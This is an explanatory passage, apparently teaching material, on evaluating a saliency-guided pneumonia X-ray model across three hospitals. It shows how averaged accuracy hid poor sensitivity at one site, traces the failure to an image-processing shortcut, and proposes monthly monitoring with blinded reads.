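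The developer shows that guidance has raised the share of the saliency map inside the radiologists' outlines from 45% to 80%, and that the maps look equally good at all three hospitals. Average accuracy on 2,000 test images has risen from 85.2% to 88.9%. Hospital C asks for separate results for each site.

| Test result | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, A and B (1,800 images) | 86% | 91% |
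| Accuracy, C (200 images) | 78% | 70% |
| Pneumonia flagged, A and B (300 cases) | 87% | 93% |
| Pneumonia flagged, C (100 cases) | 74% | 58% |

The average rose because nine out of ten test images came from the familiar hospitals. At hospital C, the guided model misses 42 of the 100 patients with pneumonia. Its sensitivity there is 58%, and even the top of the 95% confidence interval, about 68%, is far below the minimum. The review therefore stops at the first step, and no placebo runs are needed.

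Guidance probably made the model perform worse at C. The unguided model flagged twenty patients that the guided one did not flag, and the reverse happened for four. The difference of 16 points is about 3.5 standard errors, and the developer finds the same pattern with four other seeds. But the unguided model also falls short of 90%, so switching to it wouldn't solve the problem.

To find the cause, the developer takes 100 pneumonia X-rays from hospital A and reprocesses them with hospital C's image software. The guided model flagged 93 of the original images but flags only 64 of the reprocessed ones. The patients and their disease haven't changed, so the model must be sensitive to the processing. Because the processing affects the lungs as well as the background, the radiologists' outlines couldn't prevent the model from using this kind of shortcut, and a map that highlights the lungs couldn't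 reveal it.

Hospital C shouldn't use the model to reorder its queue. It could run the model without showing staff the output, to collect data for a better version. The developer might retrain the model on images with more varied processing, but would then need new test images, because the original ones from C have influenced the design.

The model can still be useful at hospitals A and B, where it flagged 93% of pneumonia cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 96%. That result barely meets the minimum, and the hospitals still need to complete the other steps. The model could also fail there as it did at C if a software update changed their images in the same way, so they should retest it before any change of scanner or image processing.

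Regular monitoring could catch changes that nobody announces. Suppose A and B together confirm 50 pneumonia cases a month, and staff count how many the model missed. At a detection rate of 93%, they would expect three or four misses. If eight or more misses trigger an alarm, false alarms would occur in about 2% of months. If the detection rate fell to 80%, the alarm would go off in about 81% of months, and if it fell to 58%, the alarm would go off almost every month.

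The count is reliable only if radiologists find the missed cases, and they might read an X-ray less carefully when the model hasn't flagged it. So each month, some radiologists should read a random sample of X-rays without seeing the model's output. When the alarm goes off, the hospitals should return to the normal reading order until they find the cause.
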